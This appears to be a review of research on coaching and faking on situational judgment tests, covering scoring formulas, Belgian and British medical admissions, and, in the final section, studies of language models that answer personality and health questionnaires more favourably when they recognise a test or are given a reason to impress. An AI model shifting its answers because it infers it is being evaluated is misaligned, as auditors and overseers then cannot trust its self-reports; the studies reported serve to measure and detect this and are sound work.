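In an invented example, students rate four responses from 1 to 7, and the experts' average ratings are 4.8, 4.5, 3.6 and 3.2. The averages are near the middle of the scale because the experts disagreed, or because none of the responses is very good or very bad. The student whose ratings have the smallest total distance from these averages gets the best score. Three students answer as follows.

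| Student | Ratings | Total distance from the key |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the responses as the experts do, with strong ratings | 7, 6, 2, 1 | 7.5 |
| Gives every response the same rating | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2.5 |
| Prefers the worst response to the best, with cautious ratings | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4.5 |

The student who ranks all four responses in the same order as the experts gets the lowest score. The student who ranks them in reverse order scores higher, and the student who expresses no opinion scores highest.

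Squared distances make it possible to separate judgment from rating habits. Let *m*ₓ and *s*ₓ be the mean and standard deviation of a student's ratings, *m*ₖ and *s*ₖ the same figures for the key, and *r* the correlation between the two sets of ratings. Then

average squared distance = (*m*ₓ – *m*ₖ)² + (*s*ₓ – *s*ₖ)² + 2*s*ₓ*s*ₖ(1 – *r*).

The first term penalises students who are more generous or harsher overall than the experts. The second penalises them for spreading their ratings more widely or more narrowly. Only the last term depends on whether they can tell good responses from bad ones. In the example, the first student's ratings correlate above 0.99 with the key, but their average squared distance from it is 3.62. Almost all of that (3.61) comes from the difference in spread, because the standard deviation is 2.55 for the student's ratings and only 0.65 for the key's.

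The formula also gives the best strategy for someone who is unsure. If a student's ratings have the same mean as the key's, the penalty is lowest when *s*ₓ = *r**s*ₖ. A student whose judgments correlate 0.5 with the experts' should therefore spread them half as widely as the experts' averages. Here that means a standard deviation of about 0.3, or a 4 for almost everything. Even perfect judgment helps little on such a scenario, since it would only reduce the penalty from 0.42, the amount for giving every response the average rating, to zero. The first student lost more than eight times that amount by giving strong ratings.

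Real tests include scenarios on which experts agree more strongly, and a student who rated everything 4 would score badly on those. Cullen and colleagues' result suggests that enough of the experts' average ratings on the CSQ were near the middle of the scale for cautious ratings to raise scores overall.

Trained students gained 0.24 standard deviations, although a gain of more than one was possible. Perhaps they found it hard to hold back when a response struck them as plainly right or wrong, or the rest of the training distracted them. A student who followed the advice consistently could do much better. If 25% of students normally pass, adding one standard deviation to everyone's score in a group would raise that group's pass rate to about 63%.

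Buyse warns that once applicants learn tricks, their scores no longer accurately reflect their ability. Avoiding extreme ratings is especially troublesome because a coach can explain it in one sentence, and it could spread among applicants without any course. Telling everybody would remove the unfair advantage, but if all applicants stayed near the middle of the scale, their ratings would show less about which responses they thought were better. Cullen and colleagues concluded from their results that caution was needed in using the CSQ for admissions.

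The SJI has no equivalent of a cautious rating. Students have to name one most likely and one least likely action, so those who don't know which actions score well can only guess. That probably explains why coached students could not exploit the scoring formula. However, the two tests also differed in their situations, their keys and the strategies that students learned, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of format. Researchers would need to coach people on the same situations in both formats to find out how much of the difference is due to format.

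Test makers could avoid the problem by asking for picks instead of ratings, but ratings have advantages too. Ployhart and Ehrhart, who compared versions of one SJT, found an internal consistency of 0.73 when people rated every response, 0.60 when they picked two and 0.24 when they picked one. But some of that advantage may be misleading. Under raw scoring, a person who habitually uses the end points loses points on item after item, which makes scores on the items agree even though the habit doesn't indicate good or bad judgment.

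### Taking rating habits out of the score

McDaniel, Psotka and colleagues (2011), in *Toward an understanding of situational judgment item validity and group differences*, proposed keeping the ratings and changing the formula. They standardised the ratings, as in the Dutch study. The first two terms in the equation then disappear and the average squared distance becomes 2(1 – *r*), so the score depends only on how well the person's pattern of ratings matches the experts'.

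In the example, the student who ranked the responses correctly now has a total distance of 0.3, and the student who ranked them backwards has 6.7. The student who rated everything 4 has no spread to divide by, so the formula gives no score. On a full test, each person's ratings are standardised across all the items, and very few people would give the same rating to everything.

McDaniel and colleagues found that the adjustment often eliminated the advantage of avoiding extremes and made items better predictors of performance. It also reduced the gap between black and white test takers, who differ on average in how often they use the end points of a scale. Raw scoring had therefore penalised even uncoached people for their rating habits. A second proposal was to drop items with average ratings near the middle of the scale, because these tended to predict performance least well. Cautious raters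 also come closest to the key on these items, so removing them makes avoiding extremes less effective.

Stemig and colleagues point out that the new scoring deals with only one coaching strategy. Teaching students which responses the experts prefer still raises their scores, because it raises *r*, the only thing that counts under the adjusted formula. A student who has been rating a poor response as the best one will score higher once she learns the experts' view, whether she has changed her mind or only memorised the answer.

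Coaches could also replace the advice to avoid extremes with simpler advice about content, such as giving all the good responses one rating and all the bad ones another. In the example, ratings of 7, 7, 1 and 1 correlate 0.96 with the key, although they ignore the differences within each pair. Ratings of 5, 5, 3 and 3 do just as well, so a coached student no longer gains anything by avoiding extremes. The student does have to know which responses are good and which are bad, but on many SJTs most people already do.

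## Paid and free coaching for Belgian medical admission

Cullen and colleagues decided what to teach their students, who gained nothing from a higher score. In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, applicants to medical school choose their own SJT coaching, sometimes pay for it, and have a university place at stake. Researchers could not assign these applicants to coaching at random, so the main difficulty is estimating how coached applicants would have scored without it.

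The Flemish exam began in 1997, after a federal law limited the number of new doctors and dentists. According to Buyse, candidates can sit it in July and again in August, and everyone who passes can enrol at the university of their choice. Roughly three in ten pass. Half of the marks come from mathematics and science, and the rest from a reasoning test, a reading test and the SJT, which counts for about 15% of the total.

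By 2008, the SJT consisted of 30 written situations, many of them conversations between doctors and patients, with four responses each. Candidates had to pick the best response, so the test used knowledge instructions. Medical experts agreed on the answer key. Vandekerckhove (2010), in *Coaching and the Flemish Medical Entrance Exam*, describes a penalty for wrong answers. With four options, it works out at a third of a point, which cancels out the average benefit of guessing.

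First-time candidates surveyed by Stemig and colleagues averaged only 15.4 on the 30 questions. The best answers evidently weren't obvious to them, so coaches could probably teach them more than Cullen and colleagues could teach American undergraduates about student life.

### Candidates who failed and tried again

*The effects of coaching on situational judgment tests in high-stakes selection* (Lievens, Buyse and colleagues, 2012) was the first study to estimate the effect of SJT coaching on real applicants. Buyse's dissertation describes the analysis in more detail. All 6,773 people who took the exam in 2008 or 2009 received a questionnaire about their preparation, and 3,585 returned usable answers. Buyse then selected 894 people who had failed in July, had tried again in August and had not paid for SJT coaching before July. Between the two sittings, 218 of them paid for an in-person or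 online course.

In August, the coached candidates averaged 16.20 and the uncoached 14.74, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. In July, however, the coached candidates had averaged 11.11, compared with 12.52 for the uncoached. The coached candidates therefore gained 5.09 points, while the uncoached gained 2.22. Dividing the 2.87-point difference in gains by the standard deviation of 4.83 gives an effect of 0.59. The July and August exams used different questions, but both groups faced the same change in difficulty, so it cancels out when their gains are compared.

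Coached candidates also had better-educated fathers, worried less about the cost of studying and did more free preparation. To allow for these differences, Buyse used 46 variables to estimate each candidate's propensity score, the probability of paying for coaching. She then paired every coached candidate with the uncoached candidate whose score was closest. If two people each had a 40% chance of buying a course and only one bought it, the recorded variables are unlikely to explain the difference in their later test results. Some pairs were still poor matches, so she repeated the analysis with only the 178 pairs whose propensity scores differed by less than 0.20.

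| Comparison | Uncoached, July | Uncoached, August | Coached, July | Coached, August | Coaching effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 894 candidates | 12.52 | 14.74 | 11.11 | 16.20 | 0.59 |
| 218 nearest pairs | 12.11 | 14.77 | 11.11 | 16.20 | 0.50 |
| 178 close pairs | 12.31 | 14.72 | 11.14 | 16.10 | 0.53 |

The effect of about 0.5 in the abstract by Lievens and colleagues fits the two matched comparisons. The 0.59 that Stemig and colleagues cite comes from the unmatched comparison. They describe it as the improvement between the first and second exams, but it is the difference between the improvements of coached candidates (1.05 standard deviations) and uncoached candidates (0.46). An effect of 0.5 amounts to about 2.4 points, or roughly two more questions right out of 30.

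Even 0.5 may be too high, because a July score is partly luck. Candidates learned their July results, so someone who did badly on the SJT by chance had a reason to buy coaching for it and would probably have done better in August anyway. Matching did not correct for this, because the July score was not one of the 46 variables. If a fraction *b* of the July gap would have remained in August without coaching, the effect for all 894 candidates is 0.30 + 0.29*b*. That is 0.59 if the whole gap would have remained, about 0.45 if half would have, and 0.30 if none would have. In either matched sample, the effect is about 0.4 if half the gap would have remained.

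The results for the rest of the exam are another reason for caution. The same method, with nearest pairs, gave coaching effects of 0.45 on the science test and 0.34 on the reasoning test. Earlier research on such tests found much smaller effects. In one meta-analysis cited by Buyse, coaching raised SAT scores by 0.09 in the verbal part and 0.16 in mathematics. In another, it raised cognitive test scores by only 0.06 in real selection. Flemish coaches may be unusually good, or people who pay for a course after failing may also study harder all summer, which would inflate the estimates for all three tests. Vandekerckhove found that more motivated candidates were more likely to take coaching, and Buyse did not measure motivation directly.

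### What a second attempt adds

The uncoached candidates gained 0.46 without a paid course, more than the retest effect of about a third of a standard deviation that Lievens, Buyse and Sackett (2005) found on the same exam in *Retest effects in operational selection settings*. The gain may be larger because everyone in the coaching study had failed in July, some through bad luck, and because many used free preparation. The August questions may also have been easier.

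These gains affect many people, since about 40% of Belgian candidates sat their exam again within four years, according to *Practice effects in medical school entrance testing*, a paper on an admission test used in Australia and New Zealand.

In the 2005 study, candidates who passed the first time did better in their studies than candidates who reached the same score on their second attempt. Suppose one candidate scores 14 on the first attempt, while another scores 10 and then 14. An average of 12 may be a fairer estimate of the second candidate's level, but an exam that counts only the latest score ignores the 10. Repeaters' weaker results are compatible with the earlier finding that their SJT scores predict performance as well as first-time scores do, because a test can rank repeaters correctly among themselves even if they all later do somewhat worse than first-time candidates with the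 same scores.

### Free preparation and paid tutors

Stemig and colleagues studied 1,085 people who sat the exam for the first time in July 2008. They asked candidates how they had prepared for the SJT and compared the scores of those who had and had not used each method. Two of the methods were free and official: a brochure from the test developers with about ten practice questions and answers, and information sessions at medical schools where candidates could try sample questions. The schools had a reason to hold these sessions because the government decided who passed and the schools had to compete for the successful candidates.

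| Preparation for the SJT | Candidates who used it | Difference in SJT score (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises in the official brochure | 69% | 0.39 |
| Information session at a university | 41% | 0.51 |
| Informal help from friends or family | 40% | 0.12 |
| Free websites | 36% | 0.07 |
| Books | 20% | –0.01 |
| Paid websites | 18% | 0.16 |
| Paid tutor | 8% | –0.19 |

After Stemig and colleagues controlled for parents' education and high school rank, the difference was 0.46 for information sessions and 0.37 for the brochure. The controls barely changed the result for paid tutors. Only 78 candidates had used a tutor, so the 95% confidence interval for that result is wide, from about –0.42 to 0.04. Tutoring may have made no difference.

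These comparisons don't account for the other methods, although candidates who attended a session were also more likely to do the brochure exercises. The published correlations can be used to separate the two. Attending a session was associated with a score about 0.46 higher after controlling for brochure use, and doing the exercises was associated with a score about 0.29 higher after controlling for session attendance.

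A short session could plausibly have such an effect. Buyse cites a laboratory experiment by Ramsay and colleagues in which a ten-minute explanation of what an SJT scored raised results by 0.34. But candidates who travel to an information session may also be keener, better organised or more interested in patients, any of which could raise their scores. Candidates who hire a tutor may do so because they expect to do badly. The survey asked only whether candidates had used a method, so one hour with a tutor counted the same as twenty.

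The controls changed the estimate little, which is not very reassuring. In Buyse's data, matching on 46 variables reduced the coached candidates' August lead only from 0.30 to 0.29 or 0.28. Taking their July scores into account raised the estimate to at least 0.5, because the coached candidates had started behind in a way the background variables didn't capture. Stemig and colleagues controlled for far fewer variables and had no earlier scores, so they could have missed a similar difference in either direction.

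The same pattern appears in Acuity Insights' *Are situational judgment tests like Casper vulnerable to coaching effects?*, which analyses 16,642 people who took Casper, an SJT in which applicants write their own answers. Applicants who took the full free practice test scored higher, and those who took a commercial course scored slightly lower. Acuity Insights sells Casper, so it has an interest in showing that commercial courses don't work, and its data have the same self-selection problem.

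### Why the Belgian results differ

The effects of 0.59 for commercial coaching and –0.19 for paid tutors are not directly comparable, because only the first allows for the coached candidates' lower starting point. On final scores alone, coached repeaters led by 0.30. Lievens and colleagues also grouped tutoring with online courses. Averaging the two paid methods in the survey of first-time candidates gives a lead of about 0.06. Compared this way, the studies differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

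If first-time candidates who paid for coaching had also started 0.29 behind, the implied effects would be 0.45 for paid websites and 0.10 for tutors. They probably did not start that far behind, because they had not failed the SJT before choosing their coaching.

The rest of the difference may come from timing. Vandekerckhove analysed both sittings of the 2008 exam using the same definition of coaching, paid training with a tutor or company. In July, coached candidates did not score significantly higher on the SJT. In August, they averaged 15.00 and the others 12.48, a difference of about half a standard deviation that remained significant after controlling for motivation, anxiety and previous attempts. The contrast therefore does not depend on how researchers define coaching, although this is not independent confirmation because many of the same candidates are in all three studies.

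Vandekerckhove suggests that people who have sat the exam can relate a tutor's advice to the real questions. Candidates also have more time in the summer, since most are busy with school or university exams before July. Stemig and colleagues add that failure may make people pay closer attention to a course. Any of these could make coaching work better the second time, but a candidate who has failed and has a free summer may also improve without a coach, so the August results probably still partly reflect extra effort.

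### What a coached score is worth

Whether these gains matter for selection depends on how coaching produces them. Stemig and colleagues use a distinction that the psychologist Samuel Messick drew in 1981.

| What coaching does | Effect on the score | Effect on validity |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches a trick without improving the skill | Rises above the candidate's real level | Can fall |
| Removes anxiety or confusion about the test | Rises to the candidate's real level | Rises |
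| Improves the skill itself | Rises along with the real level | Stays the same |

A candidate who learns to recognise the test makers' favourite phrases gains points but may be no better with patients. If a candidate misunderstood the format in July, practising it removes a source of error from the score. If a course teaches a candidate to listen before giving advice, and she later does so with patients, her higher score is accurate.

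To find out which of these had happened, Stemig and colleagues looked at grades in medical school courses on communication and interpersonal skills, where exams and exercises typically involve interacting with others. They had grades for only 154 people, because most candidates had failed the exam and not every medical school required such courses.

SJT scores correlated 0.169 with these grades. When the researchers controlled for all seven kinds of preparation, the correlation fell slightly, to 0.153. They conclude that coaching does not reduce the SJT's validity. If candidates had gained mainly by learning tricks, controlling for preparation should have raised the correlation by removing a source of error from the scores.

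However, the analysis could hardly have come out differently. By the published correlations, information sessions and the brochure together account for about 8% of the variance in SJT scores. Even if none of that 8% reflected skill, removing it would raise the correlation only from 0.169 to 0.169 / √0.92, or about 0.176. A sample of 154 students is too small to detect such a change, since the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.01 to 0.32.

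Coaching can therefore leave validity almost unchanged and still help some candidates unfairly. If the SJT alone decided admission and 30% of candidates normally passed, coaching that raised a candidate's score by 0.46 standard deviations without improving the skills being tested would raise their chance of passing to about 47%. In the Flemish exam the advantage is much smaller, because the SJT contributes only 15% of the marks.

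Stemig and colleagues also tested whether students who had prepared got better grades. Only those who had done the brochure's exercises did significantly better, averaging 0.42 standard deviations higher in the interpersonal courses after controls. The researchers doubt that ten practice questions improved students' manner with patients, and suggest that people who skip the brochure tend to be unreliable in other ways. If so, this unreliability could also explain much of the brochure's apparent effect on SJT scores, which was about as large.

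They conclude that the other kinds of coaching raised scores without improving interpersonal skill, but the grades do not establish this. Students who had attended an information session got grades 0.34 standard deviations higher, and those who had used a paid tutor got grades 0.74 higher. Both differences narrowly missed statistical significance. If tutoring was as common among these students as among all candidates, the figure for tutoring is based on about a dozen people.

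Later work also suggests that coaching does little harm to validity. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which runs an SJT called PREview, summarises a 2021 article by Charlene Zhang that compared rule-based and feedback-based coaching. Both raised SJT scores by similar amounts, and neither weakened the scores' correlations with other variables. Coaching improved people's knowledge of ineffective behaviour more than of effective behaviour. In the Dutch study of integrity, by contrast, scores rose more on the desirable options.

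### Who gets coached

People object to commercial coaching mainly because wealthier candidates can buy an advantage. The Belgian data support this concern, though the differences are small. Candidates were more likely to use a paid tutor if their parents were more educated (r = 0.08 for each parent), and less likely if they expected medical school to be a heavier financial burden (r = –0.10). Use of paid websites was not significantly related to parental education or expected financial burden.

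The obvious remedy is to offer effective coaching free to everyone, so that nobody has to buy it. Stemig and colleagues compare the Flemish brochure and information sessions with the College Board's decision in 2014 to offer free SAT practice online through the Khan Academy, an educational non-profit. Free practice should also help candidates who would otherwise lose points because the format is unfamiliar, which would make the scores more accurate.

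But some groups take up free coaching more than others. Attendance at the information sessions correlated 0.11 with mothers' education and –0.09 with the expected financial burden, about as strongly as paid tutoring did. Candidates with better school records were also more likely to attend. Stemig and colleagues therefore call for extra effort to tell disadvantaged candidates about such sessions.

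Use of the brochure, however, was almost unrelated to parents' education or finances. A brochure can reach candidates who cannot easily travel to a university, or whose parents do not know that coaching sessions exist. The evidence that the brochure raises scores is weaker than the evidence for the sessions, but an exam board that wants to treat candidates equally has good reason to put its best material for practice in the brochure.

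Equal access to coaching would still leave most of the social gap in SJT scores. These scores correlated 0.14 with mothers' education. Even if information sessions caused the whole score difference between attendees and non-attendees, unequal attendance would explain less than a fifth of that correlation.

British evidence supports the same conclusion. *An assessment of the impact of formal preparation activities on performance* (Kulkarni, Parry and Sitch, 2022) surveyed school leavers who took the University Clinical Aptitude Test in 2017. Most British medical schools use this test, which includes an SJT scored in four bands. Of 14,332 candidates, 5,439 answered questions about their preparation straight after the test, before they knew their results.

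More than half of the candidates studied had used paid materials, but these made little difference to their SJT results. After controls, the odds of reaching one of the top two bands were 1.15 times as high for people who had used paid materials, a borderline significant result. They were 1.40 times as high for those who had attended a preparation course at school. For a candidate who would otherwise have a 75% chance of reaching those bands, these figures correspond to a chance of about 78% with paid materials and 81% with a school course. Candidates who had taken the test before had 2.28 times the odds of first-time candidates.

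Time spent preparing mattered more. Candidates who prepared for over 40 hours had 3.64 times the odds of those who did not prepare, although only 34 people had not prepared. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that conscientious people both prepare for longer and do better on SJTs. As in Belgium, better candidates may therefore have prepared for longer without the preparation improving their performance.

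School courses cost candidates nothing extra, but pupils at private schools had three times the odds of attending one compared with students at sixth-form and further education colleges. Candidates from the most deprived backgrounds were also less likely to use the official practice tests, which are free to everyone online.

Preparation could not fully explain the differences between ethnic groups. Asian and Black candidates were more likely than white candidates to attend a school course and to prepare for more than 20 hours. Yet among candidates with the same reported preparation, school type and social background, the odds of reaching the top two SJT bands were 0.46 times as high for Asian candidates and 0.37 times as high for Black candidates as for white candidates. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that language and cultural norms may matter more than preparation. More free coaching might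 help individual candidates, but it is unlikely to close a gap that persists even though Asian and Black candidates already tend to prepare more.

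## Language models told to make a good impression on personality questionnaires

Researchers disagree about whether language models have habits and beliefs of their own to exaggerate, as job applicants do, but they have begun to give models the tests and instructions that psychologists developed for people. Much of this work uses personality questionnaires. As in the research on people, the two questions are whether models can give answers that make a good impression and whether they do so without being asked.

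### Fifty invented people

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, used instructed faking to test whether language models can make a good impression on personality questionnaires when told to. They studied nine models, three each from OpenAI (GPT-5 and two smaller versions), Google (the Gemini 2.5 family) and Anthropic (Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5).

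The researchers wrote descriptions of 50 invented people, or personas, and told each model to answer as each persona would rather than as itself. Each persona had a known level of each Big Five trait, which the description gave in one sentence with words such as "very" or "a bit". They drew the levels at random but made the traits go together as they do in real people, so a conscientious persona was also likely to be fairly agreeable.

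Every model answered for every persona under two instructions taken from a 1997 study of people. The honest instruction was to present yourself as you really are, and the fake-good instruction was to give a really good impression. The models also answered in two formats. In one, they rated how accurately each of 60 statements described them, from 1 to 7. In the other, they saw the same statements in 30 pairs and indicated which was more accurate and by how much.

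Okada and colleagues compared the formats using item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a person's level of a trait from the pattern of their answers. For each persona, they subtracted the honest estimate from the fake-good one, reversing the sign for neuroticism so that a positive difference always meant a more desirable profile.

There were 45 average shifts, one for each of the nine models on each of the five traits. All 45 were statistically significant and in the desirable direction with ordinary ratings, but only 4 were significant with the pairs, which the researchers had matched for desirability.

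### Why the effect sizes are not comparable with those for people

Okada and colleagues report an effect size called *d_z*, the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. The human SJT studies mostly divide by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores vary equally under both instructions and the honest and faked scores correlate *r*, then

*d_z* = *d* / √(2(1 – *r*)).

The two measures agree when *r* is 0.5. When *r* is 0.9, a *d* of 0.5 becomes a *d_z* of 1.12, even though the scores have not shifted any further. If every persona shifts by the same amount, however small, *d_z* is infinite.

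People differ greatly in how much they gain by faking. Among the students in the 2005 experiment who answered honestly first, *d_z* on the would-do questions was only about 0.37 (0.34 divided by 0.91). But one model plays all 50 personas. If it responds to the fake-good instruction much the same way each time, the shifts will vary little and *d_z* will be large.

Okada and colleagues describe the shifts on the rating scale as comparable with human faking, based on a meta-analysis by Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*. They warn that the human figures come from various questionnaires and scoring methods. A model's *d_z* could equal a human *d* without the scores having moved equally far.

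All 45 shifts on the rating scale were significant at the 1% level after correction for multiple comparisons. With 50 personas, this requires a *d_z* of nearly 0.6, so none of these shifts was small by this measure. With the pairs, a shift had to reach about 0.5 to be significant even at the 5% level, so the 41 that were not significant were not necessarily zero. Okada and colleagues note that some models still distorted their answers noticeably.

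### Two statements that sound equally good

A respondent who wants to impress can give the top rating to every flattering statement. Having to choose between two statements prevents this, but if one sounds better, the respondent can pick that one. Matching the statements for desirability is meant to make them sound equally good.

To match the statements, Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each would be in an adult, from 1 to 9. Each model rated them 30 times, and the researchers averaged the ratings. An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs so that the largest gap in desirability within any pair was as small as possible. The two statements in a pair always measured different traits, and each trait appeared 12 times. The largest gap was 0.18 points and the average was 0.03.

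| One statement | The other statement | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Respect others (agreeableness) | Remain calm under pressure (low neuroticism) | 9.00 and 9.00 |
| Get chores done right away (conscientiousness) | Make friends easily (extraversion) | 8.07 and 8.07 |
| Cut others to pieces (low agreeableness) | Dislike myself (neuroticism) | 1.00 and 1.02 |

The ratings are evidence that models can identify which answers look good. When the same two models rated 100 personality adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with average human ratings. Similarly, the cadets' average ratings at West Point almost matched those of the experienced officers.

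Matching has a drawback, because the answers depend only on differences between traits. Suppose one persona is a standard deviation better than average on all five traits, and another is a standard deviation worse on all five. In every pair, the statements point either both towards the desirable end of their traits or both towards the undesirable end. If all the statements reflect their traits equally strongly, both personas will answer "about the same" 30 times, and the questionnaire cannot distinguish them. For the same reason, a model that improves a persona equally on every trait will give the same answers as before. The small shifts may therefore show only that the format barely detects an all-round improvement, real or false, so they are not evidence that the models stopped trying to impress.

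Okada and colleagues checked how much information survived by correlating the estimated trait levels with the levels they had given the personas. These correlations were often higher with ratings, but most models still reached at least 0.50 with pairs. Some loss was inevitable. With neuroticism reversed, the five traits have an average correlation of about 0.31 in the population from which the researchers drew the personas. If the pairs revealed only how each trait compared with the persona's own average, even error-free estimates would correlate √(0.8 × (1 – 0.31)), or about 0.74, with the true levels. The pairs also provided 30 answers, compared with 60 from the rating scale, and Okada and colleagues acknowledge that this may have put the pairs at a disadvantage.

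They recommend ratings when a model has no reason to present itself favourably, and matched pairs for audits where it might have one. An earlier comparison of six models, *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (2025), found that forced choices distinguished models better than ratings did. Forced choice also seems to limit faking in people. In *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, a meta-analysis by Cao and Drasgow, scores on forced-choice personality tests were only 0.06 standard deviations higher when the stakes were high.

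### Answers that change when the test is recognisable

The experiment by Okada and colleagues shows that models can identify desirable answers when told to make a good impression. Because the models were following an instruction, it doesn't show that they choose those answers unprompted. Studies that instruct people to fake have the same limitation.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) provided the first prominent evidence of unprompted shifts in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, starting a new session for each batch so the model could not see its earlier answers. A personality questionnaire is obvious from 20 questions but hard to recognize from one.

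As the number of questions per batch rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's average conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 on a five-point scale, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, scores moved in the desirable direction by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Between batches of 1 and 10, the shift was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4 and 0.98 for Llama 3, but only 0.18 for the older Llama 2.

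Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to models inferring that someone is evaluating them. When shown five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-3.5. However, recognition did not reliably predict the size of the shift. The two Claude 3 models shifted by 0.29 and 0.62, while GPT-3.5 shifted by 0.48.

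Larger batches also make it easier to answer consistently. A model that agrees with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" scores in the middle of the neuroticism scale, close to where GPT-4 scored when given one question at a time. If given both statements together, it might agree with only one. But consistency cannot explain why GPT-4's answers became more desirable even with a single question when Salecha and colleagues told it that it was completing a personality survey. They shifted by about as much as they did with batches of five.

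The shift remained at 1.15 when the researchers worded every item positively, and fell to 0.54 when they reversed every item. A habit of agreeing cannot explain this on its own, because it would have pushed scores the other way on the reversed items.

These models are now old, but *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) found similar shifts in somewhat newer ones. O'Malley asked four OpenAI models to answer four health questionnaires as a random member of the public, presenting each questionnaire either one item at a time or as a whole. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, presenting the whole questionnaire produced significantly healthier answers. The results for two of the models were as follows.

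| Questionnaire | GPT-4o mini, single items | GPT-4o mini, whole | o1, single items | o1, whole | General population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 15.8 | 7.7 | 13.3 | 10.1 | about 3 |
| Depression | 17.5 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 11.2 | about 3 |
| Risky drinking | 2.5 | 5.2 | 11.7 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Healthy lifestyle | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.6 | 70.8 | 73.9 |

The drop in GPT-4o mini's anxiety score gives a *d* of 8.6, far larger than any in the research on people. O'Malley warns against reading it as a human effect size, because a model gives nearly the same answers on every trial and the small spread inflates *d*. The drop equals 2.4 standard deviations of scores in the general population.

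He also points out that a whole questionnaire might make a model adopt a more clinical style, or balance out the emotional tone of the individual items. He includes population averages only for orientation, since the prompt did not give the person's age or sex, but all 14 shifts towards healthier answers also brought scores closer to those averages. The models were supposed to portray an ordinary member of the public, and the healthier answers seem to have done so more accurately. Calling the shift a bias assumes that the answers to single items were undistorted.

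In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), models playing assigned characters often remarked during a series of scenarios that someone was evaluating them. The character designed to be wary of exploitation did so most often. Whether a model recognizes a test may therefore depend on its role as well as on the model itself, although the researchers ran each item only once per character.

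### Desirable answers by default

Some models give flattering answers even when they aren't told to make a good impression. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 completed a Big Five questionnaire 20 times. Its conscientiousness score averaged 4.69 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for people, or about 1.6 human standard deviations higher. It also scored more favorably than people by about one standard deviation on openness and neuroticism, and by slightly less on agreeableness. Its extraversion score of 3.10 was close to the human average of 3.18.

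A high score on a personality questionnaire does not prove that a model distorted its answers, just as a high score on a social desirability scale does not prove that an applicant did. Developers train models to be careful and helpful, so a high conscientiousness score could be accurate.

Comparisons between models suggest that desirability explains some, but not most, of their differences. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires with no instruction to impress. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the models' questionnaire scores. To interpret it, they had three psychology students rate the items without seeing the models' answers. The dimension ran from models that agreed more with statements claiming an inner life to models that agreed more with socially desirable statements.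 Six rated properties of the items explained 22.1% of the variation in how closely items were related to this dimension.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff proposed a simpler source of differences between models, a preference for one end of the scale whatever the statement says. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), they separated this preference from the trait by comparing statements that point in opposite directions. If *F* is a model's average rating on statements that indicate neuroticism, *R* its average on statements that indicate calm, and 3 the middle of the scale, then

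estimated trait = 3 + (*F* – *R*) / 2, and

estimated bias = (*F* + *R*) / 2 – 3.

A model that gives 4 to every statement has a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. A model answering so as to look calm might give 1 to the neurotic statements and 5 to the calm ones, for a trait score of 1 and no bias. Socially desirable responding therefore appears in the trait score, not in the bias.

Across 56 models, a bias towards high or low ratings accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models on the Big Five, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Meyer and colleagues conclude that social desirability does not explain this pattern. Their result doesn't rule out desirable responding, because an equal shift by every model towards the desirable end would change the averages but not the variation between models. But a researcher who ranks models by questionnaire score may mostly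 be ranking their tendency to give high or low ratings. The problem was smaller in the ten proprietary models, but remained.

### Faking good and faking bad

The undesirable ends of the Big Five are fairly mild, whereas people generally condemn the Dark Triad traits of Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (impulsivity and lack of empathy). *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.3 and Mistral Large 3, on about 1,000 situations for each of these traits. Each situation came with four responses, two of which expressed the trait. A model's score was the percentage of situations in which it chose one of those two.

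The baseline prompt stated that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. Four other prompts described an evaluation but gave no instructions on how to answer.

| | Job | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to look good | Selection for a post at a psychological treatment centre | A court review of readiness for release |
| Reason to look bad | Selection of a leader for a restructuring that will hurt employees | A forensic evaluation that could lead to treatment instead of punishment |

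When the prompt gave a reason to look good, most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism, especially in the job setting. All seven also scored lower on psychopathy in that setting, although several had started near zero and could not drop much. In the legal setting the changes were smaller, and the psychopathy scores of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 rose. Prompts that gave a reason to look bad usually raised Machiavellianism and narcissism scores, but less consistently, and their effects on psychopathy scores were mixed.

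Models might have responded less to the second kind of prompt because their training discourages antisocial answers, or because the prompt did not make the incentive clear. Popa and colleagues therefore added explicit instructions, telling models in the job setting to project a ruthless strategic profile. Most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism then rose by more than 70 percentage points. These scores must have started below 30% and ended above 70%, so the models could produce undesirable answers too.

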